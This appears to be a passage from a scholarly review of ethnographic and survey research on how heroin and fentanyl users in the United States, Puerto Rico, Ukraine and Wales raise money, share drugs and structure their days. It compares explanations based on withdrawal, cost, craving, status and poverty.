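Frank and Felix were *running partners*, meaning they shared everything they got. One evening they had a quarter-gram bag of Mexican black tar heroin, worth $20. Felix had earned it by selling heroin for a supplier who gave him one free bag for every ten he sold. If those were also $20 bags, he had to sell $200 worth to get it. Frank painted signs for local businesses, and it was his turn to pay for the next bag, which they would need in five to eight hours. At that rate, two men injecting around the clock would use three to five bags a day, which would cost each man $30 to $50.

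They took the bag to "the hole", the users' name for a gap under a freeway junction. They had to run across an exit ramp and edge along a six-inch-wide concrete beam to reach it. Max's camp, where they were staying, would have been easier, but the police might have found them there. They also wanted to avoid Hogan, a campmate who had complained all day of being dopesick and would have expected some of the heroin.

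The two men divided the bag by dissolving the heroin in water and splitting the liquid. Frank held his syringe up so that Felix could see how much water he was using. When Frank drew up his share, Felix shouted that it was more than half. Frank denied it but squirted some back, and Felix took the rest. Soon both were *nodding*, the term for the drowsy state that follows an injection.

Max then arrived, sweating and with a runny nose. He had spent the day carrying furniture, but his employer would not pay him until the job was finished the next day. Felix gave him the "cotton", the scrap of cigarette filter they had drawn the heroin through, and left it wet so that Max could get a small dose out of it. This would prevent the worst of withdrawal until morning. It was worth $2 at most, which a beggar could usually raise in a couple of hours even on a bad day.

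### What a gift obliges

Felix's gift was partly in return for a place to stay. Police had evicted him and Frank the week before, and they had moved into Max's camp, so Max expected a cotton from them at least once a day. Felix and Frank also knew that Max would soon be paid and would probably help them when they needed it. Hogan had a reputation for being lazy and always broke, so they had little hope of getting anything back from him.

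Bourgois and Schonberg call such arrangements a *moral economy*, the shared rules of giving, owing and repaying by which users keep one another supplied. They drew on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied how gifts distribute scarce goods and prestige where people do not rely on markets. On Edgewater Boulevard people exchanged small amounts of heroin, sips of wine and spare change, and Bourgois and Schonberg thought most could not have survived alone.

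Pooling money works like insurance, because it leaves users' average income unchanged but reduces the number of days on which they get nothing. Suppose that each of two men raises $20 on two days out of three, independently of the other. Alone, each gets nothing on one day in three. If they pool their money, they both get nothing on only one day in nine. On four days in nine they have $20 between them, so each gets half his usual amount, which may be enough to hold off severe withdrawal.

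A partnership doesn't protect either partner when the same thing keeps both from getting money, such as heavy rain on a day when both are begging. Frank and Felix were better protected because sign-painting work and heroin customers would not necessarily run short at the same time.

People could also get heroin in exchange for a service. At sunrise one day, a man named Sonny woke Hank and asked him for an injection in the neck, because on cold mornings Sonny could no longer find a usable vein elsewhere. Sonny had been out scavenging all night without a syringe because he feared the police would search him. Hank was beginning to feel sick and had no money for a morning dose. He gave the injection, and Sonny left him the cotton.

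A man who made a lot of money at once already owed part of it. *Intimate apartheid* (Bourgois and Schonberg 2007) reports that Carter, who lived mainly by theft, said that after a successful burglary he first had to look after the people who had looked after him. This obligation made it hard to save, but giving heroin away on a good day could be a sensible way to prepare for a bad one. Carter also joked that he woke up every morning with a debt, because he was already starting to sniffle from withdrawal.

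Running partners sometimes cheated each other despite the rules about sharing. A chapter on running partners in Bourgois and Schonberg's *Righteous Dopefiend* describes how Scotty told his partner Petey that their heroin was finished, apparently injected what was left while Petey slept, and died of an overdose. Hank then became Petey's partner. When a back injury and an abscess kept Hank from working, the two lived on what Petey made by begging. Petey thought this entitled him to more than half the heroin, and Hank suspected him of injecting secretly at night. Schonberg, who was staying with them, saw Petey hide two syringes in the lining of his shirt. Even so, Petey went out the next morning and came back for Hank once he had enough money for a bag.

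### Waiting for money and going after it

Bourgois and Schonberg noticed that the black and white men in the group raised money differently. Most of the white men relied on passive begging, or "flying a sign". They stood at freeway ramps in ragged clothes, looking at the ground and holding cardboard signs on which they asked for help. They also did odd jobs for local businesses, such as sweeping pavements or unloading lorries, often for less than the minimum wage. Some employers paid a man only enough for one morning dose, so that withdrawal would bring him back for work the next day. The white men added to this income by collecting cans, searching rubbish bins and stealing when they saw an easy chance.

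These men described themselves as beaten by addiction. Many said they could no longer get high and injected only to avoid being sick. They told people they were homeless even when they had somewhere to stay, because this got them help.

The African American men more often went out looking for money. They got more of their income from burglary, especially of building sites, warehouses and car boots. Some watched a site beforehand or dressed as maintenance or delivery workers. They had regular buyers for stolen goods, and some businesses told them what to steal. They thought passive begging demeaning, so when they asked strangers for money they usually offered a service, such as washing a windscreen, or tried to joke, persuade or threaten people into paying. They dressed as fashionably as they could and often hid their homelessness, and most considered themselves successful outlaws.

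To find out how far the contrast held outside this small group, Bourgois and colleagues used a larger survey of San Francisco drug injectors from 2000 to 2005. It included 1,068 black and white men who injected heroin daily. These are some of the results for men aged 45 and over:

| | African American men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Received money from panhandling | 17% | 33% |
| Described themselves as homeless | 60% | 72% |
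| Used methadone in the past year | 24% | 43% |
| Had been in prison | 71% | 57% |

The black men were less likely to beg, as the fieldworkers expected, but two-thirds of the older white men also reported no begging income. The survey showed no significant difference between black and white men in how many had income from jobs, crime, social services, or family and friends, although the fieldwork had suggested it would. Bourgois and colleagues think that some men forgot their sources of income or did not want to admit to crime in a formal interview. The contrast may also have been unusually sharp on Edgewater Boulevard, where black and white injectors lived side by side, insulted each other in racist terms and defined themselves partly by their differences from the other group.

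### Racism, work and the police

The men tended to attribute the contrast to character. White men called the black men thieves, and black men said the whites had no initiative or self-respect. Bourgois and Schonberg reject both explanations and look for the causes in how other people treated the men and what work their families had done.

Begging paid black men less. Passers-by who gave to white beggars seemed to fear even the oldest and feeblest black men in the group. The police also enforced the laws against loitering and aggressive begging more strictly against black men. Most of the local businesses that hired homeless workers were openly racist, and their owners were often hostile to the black men. A black man therefore had less to gain and more to risk by standing on a ramp with a sign. The men themselves gave other reasons, saying that begging was boring or not like them.

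Family history also affected how the men felt about asking for work. The African American men's parents had moved to San Francisco during the Second World War from east Texas and Louisiana, where lynching had been common. They found unionised work in shipyards, docks and steel plants, but most of these jobs had since disappeared. Bourgois and Schonberg think that memories of slavery and of union resistance made it especially humiliating for their sons to plead with a boss for a few hours' work. Many of the white men had worked as boys for their fathers, who were small businessmen such as bar owners or sign painters.

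All the African American men had been in juvenile institutions for gang fighting before they started using heroin. Most of the white men first went to jail in their early twenties, for crimes they committed to pay for the drug. Young people on the street respected ageing black gang members, while ageing white addicts had no comparable role. Bourgois and Schonberg use the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term *habitus* for dispositions that people acquire from such experiences and take to be their own nature.

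In December 1998 a Christmas tree seller hired Carter, the only African American hired from the group. The boss fired him for taking a five-hour break, then took him back after making him admit it in front of the other workers. As punishment, Carter had to work alone at the back of the lot, where he could not earn tips. He told Bourgois that the work bored him and that stealing gave him a rush, but he said nobody could drag him away from a job with a dental plan and other benefits. He gave Schonberg $60 to hold, half the deposit for a methadone programme, and worked until the end of the season. The programme had a month's waiting list, and by the time he was eligible the job had ended and he could not pay.

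What Carter told Bourgois about the rush of stealing resembles the accounts of Preble and Casey's users, who found their purpose in the daily work of getting heroin. But his other answers suggest that he would have given up stealing for a decent job.

The explanation is plausible, but the fieldwork supports some parts of it better than others. Bourgois and Schonberg could observe how passers-by and employers treated the men, but not whether a father's loss of a shipyard job led his son to refuse to beg thirty years later. Testing that would require comparing black and white men whose families had done similar work.

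### From careers to suffering

Like Preble and Casey, Bourgois and Schonberg recognised users' skill, calling the Edgewater group "amazingly effective hustlers". But they were more concerned that most Americans, including the homeless themselves, blamed addiction and poverty on personal failings. Praising a hustler's skill does little to challenge this view, since a reader can admire the skill and still blame him for his addiction and poverty.

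Bourgois and Schonberg call their theory *lumpen abuse*. Karl Marx used "lumpen" contemptuously for people whom economic change had pushed out of productive work altogether. Bourgois and Schonberg keep the economic meaning but drop the contempt. They use "abuse" for both the harm that institutions do to these people and the harm that these people do to one another and themselves.

After the state transport department cleared the camps beside the freeway, local business owners paid Hank, Felix and Carter $20 each to cut down the remaining bushes. The men needed the bushes to hide their shelters, but $20 would buy a bag of heroin, and they reasoned that someone else would do the work if they refused.

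Illness was another reason to write about suffering. Scotty weighed 115 pounds when he died at 36. Petey's liver failed, and he weighed 94 pounds in intensive care. The hospital discharged him after about two months, and Schonberg found him begging in the rain again, with the sores on his face reopened. Hank received expensive hospital treatment for a spinal infection, but the police confiscated his antibiotics three days after he returned to the street. Earlier ethnographers mostly met younger users, so they were less likely to see how years of injecting end.

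In a generally admiring review, the San Francisco Bay Guardian called *Righteous Dopefiend* an "often dense ethnography" but thought its portraits of individuals kept the reader going. Bourgois and Schonberg had acknowledged a more serious problem in *Intimate apartheid*, which was that describing and photographing differences between black and white users could reinforce the stereotypes they were criticising. The survey reduces this risk somewhat by showing how many men did not fit the pattern.

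### How inactive were they?

Some members of the group spent much of the day standing still. Ben, mocking Petey, said Petey stood for sixteen hours at the exit of a fast-food drive-through. Carter said he would go out to steal in the morning and come back after dark to find Petey still at the same spot.

Begging can take this long because the income is uneven. On the morning after Schonberg stayed with him and Hank, Petey had enough for a $20 bag after about an hour and a half. But if it takes two hours to beg $2 on a bad day, a bag would take twenty hours. Petey could not know in advance what kind of day he would have. He was physically inactive for most of the hours he spent working for his supply, but he stayed at his spot even when his feet were infected, at one point standing on one leg with his eyes closed. He also refused a lift to the hospital because he was afraid of becoming dopesick.

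At other times the users were asleep or sedated. They nodded after injecting, and many of the white men drank heavily and fell asleep around sunset, while the black men often stayed up all night smoking crack. One evening Hank complained that Petey had gone to bed when he should have been out begging, since they had nothing for the next morning. Hank got so sick that night that he kept getting up to pace around the camp.

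Hank's hospital stays show what happened when someone else provided the drugs. During one stay, a nurse left a bag of morphine behind, and Petey could stay at Hank's bedside for two days without going out to beg. During a later stay, doctors gave Hank enough opioids to end his withdrawal. He became friendly and cooperative, washed and shaved, and rewired the television to avoid paying for it. Both men were very ill, so these events can't tell us how healthy users would have behaved. But neither man seems to have missed begging while he had a supply, and Hank still found things to do.

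## Later fieldwork in Puerto Rico, Ukraine and the fentanyl market

Most of the earlier fieldwork took place in large American cities where users depended on heroin. Later researchers have worked in small towns, in a Ukrainian industrial city, and in places where fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, has replaced heroin. Their findings help show which parts of the older accounts apply generally and which depended on the price of heroin or on life in New York or San Francisco.

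### Begging and washing cars in rural Puerto Rico

*‘It gives you nothing but it takes away everything’* (Abadie, Syron and colleagues, 2018) describes people who injected drugs in rural Puerto Rico. The researchers followed participants as they hustled, bought drugs and visited shooting galleries. They also gave eighteen people disposable cameras and asked them to photograph whatever made them happy or sad, their favourite activities and their injecting equipment.

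The photography was part of a larger two-year study in which half the participants injected four or more times a day. People needed $11 to $100 a day (about $4,000 to $36,500 a year), and sometimes more, for small bags of heroin and cocaine, depending on how often they injected. Cocaine probably explains some of the frequent injecting, because it wears off much faster than heroin.

In the larger study, 87 per cent were unemployed. They begged at the doors of pharmacies, bakeries, discount stores and banks, washed cars, bagged or carried groceries at supermarkets, and watched over parking lots. These hustles bring in small sums, and only while customers are coming and going, so people have to stay in one place for much of the day. Abadie and colleagues do not mention theft or drug selling, which brought in much of the Harlem users' money, but they were giving examples, not a complete list.

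A small market also offers fewer jobs in the drug trade. In cities such as San Juan and Caguas, some shooting galleries have a manager who picks up used needles and supplies clean ones for a fee. Rural galleries have too few visitors to make this worthwhile, so nobody there could earn heroin the way Mack did in his cousin's Harlem gallery.

Participants judged this life harshly. The essay's title comes from Orvi, who lost a leg after an infected abscess went untreated. Others had lost spouses, homes, cars and careers, or had seen social services take their children. Nobody Abadie and colleagues quote describes the daily hustle as a source of purpose, although Preble and Casey's thesis suggests that some would. However, the researchers had asked for pictures of sad things, which invited people to talk about loss.

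The happier pictures often showed home, where people went to enjoy their high while they cleaned, watched television, looked after plants or played with their pets, including roosters. Most of the photographers had somewhere to live, although one in three people in the larger study had been homeless in the past year. The researchers had also asked them not to photograph anyone buying or selling drugs, and at the *puntos*, where dealers sell, visitors have to hide even their phones. The pictures are therefore good evidence of what people valued, but not of how much of the day they spent getting drugs.

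### Reliable and unreliable days in Dnipro

Owczarzak, Chien and colleagues (2022) studied the order of daily activities in *A qualitative exploration of daily path and daily routine*. Between March and August 2018, they interviewed 22 men and 8 women who injected drugs in Dnipro, a Ukrainian city of about a million people. Participants described a typical weekday from the moment they woke up. On a printed map, they marked roughly where they earned money, bought drugs and injected, and estimated when they arrived at and left each place.

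The market differed from the American ones. Fentanyl had hardly reached it, and many people made drugs at home. Some buyers paid through a banking app and collected the drug from a hidden stash. The participants used a range of drugs, so their routines cannot be attributed to heroin alone.

Owczarzak and colleagues sorted the routines by how predictable they were:

| Routine | People | Money | Buying and using drugs |
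|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 12 | Unreliable | Sellers, places and companions keep changing |
| Somewhat predictable | 9 | Steady for some, irregular for others | Some parts stay the same and others change |
| Predictable | 9 | Reliable | The same dealer or stash, and the same few people or nobody |

Myron, aged 40, had an unpredictable routine. He looked for a day's work on a building site. If nobody hired him, he searched for scrap metal on new building sites, in abandoned buildings and at old dumps. He usually did this with one acquaintance, but they often ran into other users collecting scrap. The group would pool its metal and send one person to sell it at the recycling centre. They then bought drugs with the money and used them immediately. Myron had about ten acquaintances with whom he might do this, and if he lost his supplier, one of them could lead him to a new one.

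On a day like Myron's, each uncertain step affects the next. If a foreman turns him down, he has no wage and must look for scrap. Where he finds it affects whom he meets, and how much they can buy depends on the size of the group and the weight of the metal. They inject straight away, so where they buy largely determines where they inject. A man with a pension avoids most of this uncertainty because he knows in the morning how much money he has and can go to his usual dealer.

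The influence may also run the other way, with heavy use making routines unpredictable. Owczarzak and colleagues note that unpredictable routines could accompany periods of heavy use, when people needed more money to hold off withdrawal than some jobs paid. A man in such a period might leave steady work because it did not pay for his drugs, and his days would then become irregular.

Some users had reliable money without a job. Viktor had no wage, pension or benefit and lived with his mother. He bought drugs for other people, who paid him in drugs or cash, much as a cop man did in Harlem. He and a few friends took turns fetching the drugs, usually from the same dealer, and he said his routine never varied. Tetiana, aged 42, could not get work because of her criminal record and lived on child benefits and money from her boyfriend. She and people she knew pooled money to buy drugs from a former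 schoolmate. After her morning injection, she cleaned the apartment and spent the rest of the day online, which she called a "drab existence". An ethnographer waiting in a copping area would probably not have met her.

Some people had partly predictable days. Sergiy worked full time in a plastics factory and injected three or four times a day. He and three co-workers shared the cost of a stash before work or at lunch and injected in the locker room. Ivan stole mobile phones every day with a friend he had known since high school, but they moved around the city so much that they kept buying and injecting in different places. Petro parked cars without permission, in a different lot each day, but mostly injected alone at home. His case shows that users with irregular incomes can still keep part of their day regular if they have a home to go back to.

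An unpredictable day is not necessarily busy. Sergiy, who had a full-time job and up to four injections to fit in, may well have had less free time than Myron. Some participants said they travelled all over the city, but their own maps showed nearly everything in one district. They may have been exaggerating, but Owczarzak and colleagues point out that even one district of a large city is hard to cross on foot. All thirty participants had somewhere to live, so the study offers no comparison with people like the Edgewater group.

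### San Francisco: fentanyl at $10 a gram

Preble and Casey argued that weak, expensive heroin forced users to work full time to get it. If they were right, users should have to work less when a strong opioid becomes cheap. Roughly this change happened in San Francisco around 2019, when fentanyl became widely available and then displaced the black tar heroin that the Edgewater group had injected.

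For *Innovation and adaptation* (2024), Ciccarone, Holm and colleagues interviewed 34 people they met through three syringe programmes in the city in September and November 2022. Most had injected drugs in the past but now smoked fentanyl. They usually paid $10 a gram, though the price ranged from $5 to $20. A stronger product called "clean" cost $20 to $50. These prices are for a gram of street powder, only a small part of which is fentanyl.

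Daily cost varied with how much people smoked. Cedric made a gram last three or four days, which at $10 a gram is about $3 a day. Randall used about a gram a day, and Russell used two or three, which cost $20 to $30. Even Russell's habit, at the usual price, cost no more than the low end of the $30 to $50 a day that Frank or Felix would have needed for heroin around the clock, before adjusting for inflation. But if he bought only "clean", the same amount would cost him $40 to $150. Cheap fentanyl makes a small habit inexpensive, but a user can lose the saving by smoking more or buying a stronger product.

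Several people smoked fentanyl at least once an hour, including Karl, even though he said he would not start to feel withdrawal until the end of the day. Russell sometimes smoked because he was bored, and for Oliver it had become a social pastime. Someone with a gram can smoke all afternoon without buying again, so how often people use fentanyl is a poor guide to how often they have to find money.

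In *Stability or versatility*, Ondocsin, Mars and colleagues (2025) examined this fieldwork's 32 interviews with people who used fentanyl. Jamie, a woman in her thirties, said that looking for black tar heroin, getting it and finding a vein used to take up her whole day. Now she could smoke some fentanyl and then "have a day", and she felt able to get a job. Her account fits Preble and Casey's argument, but smoking also spared her the search for a vein, so she might have gained time even if fentanyl had cost as much as heroin.

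Although fentanyl was cheap, some users still depended on a particular neighbourhood or on other users. Lana said she was "chained" to the Tenderloin, a poor downtown neighbourhood, because she could not find fentanyl anywhere else. Valerie sometimes wanted to inject but needed a "street doctor", another user who is good at finding veins, and complained that one might ask for $5 and a piece of fentanyl worth perhaps $30. Hank had done the same job for Sonny on Edgewater Boulevard in return for a cotton.

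People still offered each other hits and passed on the dark residue that builds up in pipes, which some users prized. But they also had a new reason to refuse, because sharing could cause an overdose. On Edgewater Boulevard, a user who refused to share mainly had to consider his reputation. Clay generally avoided sharing because of the overdose risk, though he would probably help someone he knew well who was very sick. Jamie once let a man smoke from her foil when he told her he was sick, and then had to revive him.

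### Philadelphia: shorter relief and heavy sedation

In Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood with a large open-air drug market, fentanyl usually also contains a veterinary sedative. For several years this was xylazine, which users call *tranq*. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* (Montero, Bourgois and Friedman, 2022) draws on participant observation in Philadelphia since 2007 and in Tijuana, Mexico, since 2018. Long-time heroin users in Philadelphia remembered 8 to 12 hours of comfort before withdrawal began. With the newer mixture, users reported a high of 5 to 6 hours on average.

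Sedation takes up part of that time. Suppose a dose of heroin keeps a user well for ten hours but leaves him too drowsy to work for one of them. He has nine hours to find money for the next dose. If a dose of fentanyl and xylazine keeps him well for six hours but knocks him out for three of them, he has only three hours left. Even if this dose costs half as much as the heroin, he has to earn one and a half times as much per hour.

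Some users injected methamphetamine, a stimulant, to put off withdrawal sickness. Suzy, aged 24, said that when she started to get sick, it held her for about six more hours, long enough to go out and make money. Mike, who collected scrap metal at night, said it worked only once, because a second shot left a person wired and sick. Montero and colleagues found that the stimulant suited the users' main ways of making money, since women mainly sold sex and men mainly collected scrap, both mostly at night.

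Buying still took the kind of knowledge Agar had tried to record. Dealers might give out good samples in the morning and sell something worse later. Buyers therefore asked people nearby which corner had the best drugs and how long ago they had tried them.

The fieldwork in Tijuana focused on homeless people deported from the United States. One user there said opioids sold in 50-peso bags, about $2 each. A small balloon of methamphetamine cost half as much and could last several days. Someone who had one could add a pinch to another person's injection and ask for a taste of the opioid in return.

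For *Anything can happen*, Reed, Martín González and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 opioid users approached on the street in Kensington in January and February 2024. Thirty-four said they regularly fell into deep sedation and woke to find belongings missing. Twenty-two had walked around while sedated, and some came to in traffic or in another part of the city. Reed and colleagues did not time how long people were unconscious. Kendall, aged 43, said fentanyl alone had lasted her about six hours, but with xylazine she seemed to be sick again every two hours. She said she was regularly raped and robbed while unconscious, and had once woken in hospital with $100 missing.

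Someone who wakes up sick and finds they have been robbed has to raise the same money again. Four of the 40 people interviewed said they had to concentrate on making money, or that the cost left them unable to do anything except hustle. The other 36 may have had just as hard a time, since the interviewers asked about the harms of xylazine, not how people earned their living.

*Tranq burn* (Ciccarone, Karandinos and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with thirty people in Philadelphia in October 2023. Participants said their veins failed soon after they began injecting the mixture, so each injection took longer. Joseph had to buy and smoke crack cocaine in the morning before he could find a vein. Opioids from outside Kensington did not relieve xylazine withdrawal, which tied users to that neighbourhood. Many also had large open wounds. Chris, who was 23, could barely get up on some mornings.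 He said people took stimulants to avoid being robbed in their sleep and to be able to do what they had to do.

In Connecticut, *Zeroing in on xylazine* combined survey data with interviews and found that unemployed people were more likely to report using the drug. Interviewees described sedation so heavy that it kept them from getting to work or from being active once there. The survey recorded employment and xylazine use at the same time, so it cannot show whether xylazine caused people to lose their jobs or whether people without jobs were more exposed to it.

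In Baltimore, 78.5 per cent of the 703 opioid users surveyed between 2023 and 2025 for *Perceptions and Experiences of Xylazine, Disparities in Xylazine Awareness* took heroin or fentanyl daily or almost daily. Among the Philadelphia syringe programme clients in *It's my frenemy*, 90 per cent were homeless and earned less than $1,000 a month, or about $33 a day, for drugs and everything else.

Philadelphia's supply has changed again since the xylazine interviews. *Responding to medetomidine in Philadelphia* reports that medetomidine, another veterinary sedative, was in 29 per cent of the city's fentanyl samples in May 2024 and 87 per cent in November. Emergency visits for severe opioid withdrawal more than doubled at the end of that year. Hochstatter, Nadel and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing rapid changes in the prevalence and concentration of key compounds*, found that the concentration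 of fentanyl in Kensington's drugs fell over the same period. Weaker fentanyl and worse withdrawal would give users reason to buy more often, but heavy sedation would make it harder for them to raise the money. The interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024, too early to show how users coped with these changes.

None of these studies of the fentanyl market measured how many hours a day users spent getting money and drugs. Researchers could measure this with activity logs like those six heroin users in Houston kept before and after they started methadone, if users recorded sedation separately from ordinary sleep. Heavily sedated people could not fill in such a log reliably, so researchers would also need a companion's account or a device that records movement.

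## Why some heroin users are busy and others are not

Ethnographers have rarely counted the hours heroin users spend getting money and drugs, so comparisons between field studies are rough. The table gives the year of publication where the fieldwork dates are unclear.

| Place and years | People studied | Main hustles | Regularity of the day | Signs of inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1960s | Users in four poor neighbourhoods, hospital patients | Theft, small dealing | Full days built around the next purchase | A short high after each injection |
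| San Francisco Bay Area, published 1979 | 100 women | Prostitution, dealing | Often interrupted by sickness and arrest | One woman's partner waited at home for her money |
| Harlem, 1978–82 | 201 users | Steering, touting, copping, theft | Income and doses changed from day to day | No crime for gain or paid drug work on at least a fifth of daily users' days |
| Four US cities, published 1985 | 124 Black men | Theft, lawful work | Fairly fixed hours | Ordinary leisure once the day's heroin was paid for |
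| San Francisco camps, 1994–2006 | About 20 at a time | Begging, odd jobs, burglary | For some, a new bag every five to eight hours | Nodding, drinking, standing for hours to beg |
| Malmö, 2009–12 | 27 women, 14 mainly using heroin | Dealing, theft, fraud, selling sex | Steadier for women with regular customers | Not recorded |
| Rural Puerto Rico, published 2018 | 18 photographers from a larger study | Begging, washing cars | Tied to the hours when shops had customers | Time at home after injecting |
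| Dnipro, 2018 | 30 people using various drugs | Day labour, scrap, theft, buying for others | Predictable for 9, partly so for 9, unpredictable for 12 | One woman spent most of the day online |
| San Francisco, 2022 | 34 people, most smoking fentanyl | Not recorded | Frequent smoking, less searching | Smoking out of boredom |
| Philadelphia, 2023–24 | 30 and 40 people in two interview studies | Selling sex, collecting scrap | Broken up by sedation and withdrawal | Long spells of deep sedation |

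In nearly all these places, users who had to find each dose themselves were busy. Those who were less busy mostly had a reliable income, a partner who paid, or a drug strong enough to knock them out. A busy day could also be monotonous, like Petey's days begging in San Francisco.

### What five explanations predict

The field studies suggest five explanations for this activity: recurring withdrawal, the high price of heroin for people with no reserve, a craving that grows while pleasure does not, the status and meaning of street life, and poverty that came before the drug. These explanations imply different behavior from a user who buys one day's heroin at a time and then comes into a month's supply. If only withdrawal or cost kept him hustling, he should stop until the supply runs low. If craving drives him, he may finish it in a week. If he values street life, he should keep hustling. If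 he hustled because he was poor, he still needs money for food and rent.

Withdrawal explains well when heroin users work. Petey could skip two days of begging when a nurse's forgotten morphine kept him from getting sick. But withdrawal does not explain why users have to hustle, since a doctor addicted to morphine gets sick on much the same schedule and does not have to. It also does not explain why even Harlem's irregular users made money from crime.

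Cost explains the doctor's case better. Suppose a user's heroin costs $40 a day, $10 of which he covers from other income, and his hustle pays $5 an hour. He has to hustle for six hours a day. If the price halves, he needs only $10 more and can stop after two hours, which cuts his work by two-thirds. If he doubles his dose because heroin is cheaper, he is back to six hours. A reserve also matters, because someone with a week's heroin at home can cope with a missing seller or a day in bed.

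Many American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam evidently had no need to hustle for it and did not become idle. Winick (1991), in *Social Behavior, Public Policy, and Nonharmful Drug Use*, reports that about 19 per cent of enlisted men there were addicted to heroin that was cheap, freely available and 80 to 95 per cent pure. The army could not identify them by their work and had to use urine tests. Heavy users who escaped detection had about the same rates of promotion and disciplinary action as occasional users, although this comparison is somewhat biased because a man who could no longer do his job was more likely to be caught.

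Users seldom build up a reserve when they get the chance, and neither withdrawal nor cost explains why. The theory of *incentive sensitisation*, which the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993, could explain it. Their theory distinguishes wanting a drug from liking it, and holds that repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system over-responsive to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a syringe or a familiar street corner. These cues then make the user want the drug more and more, although it gives no more pleasure than before and perhaps less. The change can long outlast withdrawal, so someone who has not used heroin for months may want it badly on returning to a place where they used to buy it.

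Several observations fit the theory. Gaston, the Harlem juggler, injected eight of the ten bags in his stock. Users in Tajikistan took extra heroin in bigger doses instead of saving it, though growing tolerance could explain some of that. Karl, in San Francisco, smoked fentanyl far more often than was necessary to avoid withdrawal.

None of these ethnographers measured craving, and much of the early evidence for sensitisation came from experiments on rats. Wanting heroin also does not determine how a person gets it. One man may break into a warehouse while another waits for his girlfriend to bring some home. Winick also cites a follow-up of Vietnam veterans 10 to 15 years after discharge, in which former heroin addicts were no more likely than other soldiers to be using drugs. They had left the places they associated with heroin, which fits the theory's emphasis on cues, but any lasting change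 heroin had made in their brains had not kept them using.

Ben is the best single example of status and meaning keeping a user busy. He went back to selling marijuana cigarettes in Harlem the day after a large burglary because he did not like to be bored. *Drugs-Crime Connection Among Stable Addicts* (Faupel 1996) likewise found that an addict's main hustle was a source of identity and prestige as well as money. *Anthropology and epidemiology on drugs* reports that long-term street addicts in Switzerland were unenthusiastic about heroin on prescription, but this may have been more because they disliked the clinics than because they missed street life.

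Other people, like Jamie after fentanyl became cheap, were glad to hustle less, and Carter seemed ready to give up stealing for a decent job. Status seems to explain more about which hustle people choose than about whether they hustle. Some of the African American men on Edgewater Boulevard preferred burglary partly because they found begging demeaning, but they needed money either way.

If poverty is the main cause, a better lawful job should reduce crime among people who use heroin every day. Faupel (1988) examined this in *Heroin Use, Crime and Employment Status*, using interviews with 544 daily users in five American cities, and found only partial support. Poverty helps explain why people with small habits hustle and why richer users are much less visible. In a New York State survey that Winick cites, families with incomes of $50,000 or more reported more illicit drug use than any other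 income group, without comparable signs of dysfunction. The survey covered all illicit drugs, so it is only indirect evidence about heroin. But poverty alone cannot explain why daily users in Harlem made much more from crime than irregular users did.

The cost of heroin and the lack of a reserve therefore best explain why one dependent user is busy and another is not. Users have to obtain each dose in time to avoid withdrawal. Craving is one reason they use up any reserve, and those who are poor have few ways to replace it except hustling.

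### How one person's days change

The same person may be orderly one year and desperate the next. In *Shooting Dope*, Faupel (1991) drew on hundreds of hours of life-history interviews with addicts around Wilmington, Delaware, and related such changes to two conditions. One is the *availability* of heroin, or how easily a person can get it given his money, his contacts and the number of sellers. The other is *life structure*, the regular pattern of work, family duties or hustling that divides up his day.

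| | Structured day | Unstructured day |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin hard to get | Occasional user | Street junkie |
| Heroin easy to get | Stable addict | Free-wheeling addict |

An addict can be stable without a lawful job. Faupel found that the main hustle was more or less a full-time occupation, and that the structure it gave the day kept the habit from becoming uncontrollable. For instance, a shoplifter who has to be alert in the shops all morning and meet his buyer at four has good reason not to inject whenever he feels like it.

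A large windfall can upset this arrangement. A man with $5,000 can stop going to the shops and inject all day, which makes him a free-wheeling addict. By the time the money is gone, his tolerance has risen and he may have lost touch with his buyer. He is now a street junkie with no routine for supporting his bigger habit, so he takes whatever chance comes up.

The relation between heroin and crime changes too. *Drugs-Crime Connections* (Faupel and Klockars, 1987) is based on the life histories of 32 addicts. An expensive habit forced them into crime only during certain periods of their lives. At other times, a good criminal income allowed them to use more heroin. In *Heroin use and criminal careers*, Faupel (1987) similarly concluded that the same addict could be a skilled specialist at one time and an opportunist at another.

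Morgan and Bennett, in *Variations in the Accomplishment of Persistent Heroin Use in Wales*, found comparable changes among 51 current or recent users, whom Morgan interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Each person helped him to draw a diagram of their heroin use from the time it became daily. They then talked about the daily routine in periods when use was rising, falling or stable. Morgan and Bennett distinguished four lifestyles:

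- *Domestic users* kept up a fairly conventional home life. Thirty-two people had lived this way.
- *Top boys* made their living from the drug trade and often used crack as well. Twelve had done this.
- Users *on the wander* were homeless in the city centre and lived by shoplifting and begging. There had been seventeen of them.
- Users *on the run* had no settled home either, but kept apart from other homeless people and pursued crack and heroin through many different schemes. Ten had lived like this.

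These numbers add up to 71, so many of the 51 had lived in more than one way. Gerwyn was a domestic user until he lost his car and then his home. In the city centre he could not bring himself to steal, and because nobody knew him, people cheated him when he tried to buy heroin. In Faupel's terms, he had lost his easy supply and the structure of his day at about the same time. Mo ran a profitable dealing business, but when he was smoking heroin he no longer wanted to drive around making deliveries, and the business ended.

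Amber, who lived on the run, often made hundreds of pounds a day from sex work, theft and fraud. She spent it all on heroin and crack, and would stay awake for four or five days before collapsing. She was extremely busy, but her days had almost no structure.

The types in such schemes depend partly on the researcher's judgement. When Morgan and Bennett separately sorted ten sets of interview extracts, they agreed on eight. *Baby Boomer Drug Users* draws on the life histories of 65 people who used heroin or methamphetamine. Its approach resembles Faupel's, dividing their careers by social roles and control over drug use into four phases: controlled users, marginal users, hustlers and junkies.

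Faupel's scheme describes these conditions better than it explains how people move between them. Losing a routine can lead to heavier use, but heavier use can also destroy a routine, as when Joe, one of the Welsh users, began arriving late for work because he had been up all night smoking heroin. The interviews also relied on memory. Of the 32 people Faupel and Klockars interviewed, 24 were in custody or under supervision at the time, and those in custody may have remembered their good years as more orderly than they were.

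### Users whom street studies miss

Ethnographers who do fieldwork in copping areas tend to miss stable addicts with homes and lawful jobs. By contrast, national surveys often miss homeless people because they have no fixed address, according to the introduction to Lambert's collection.

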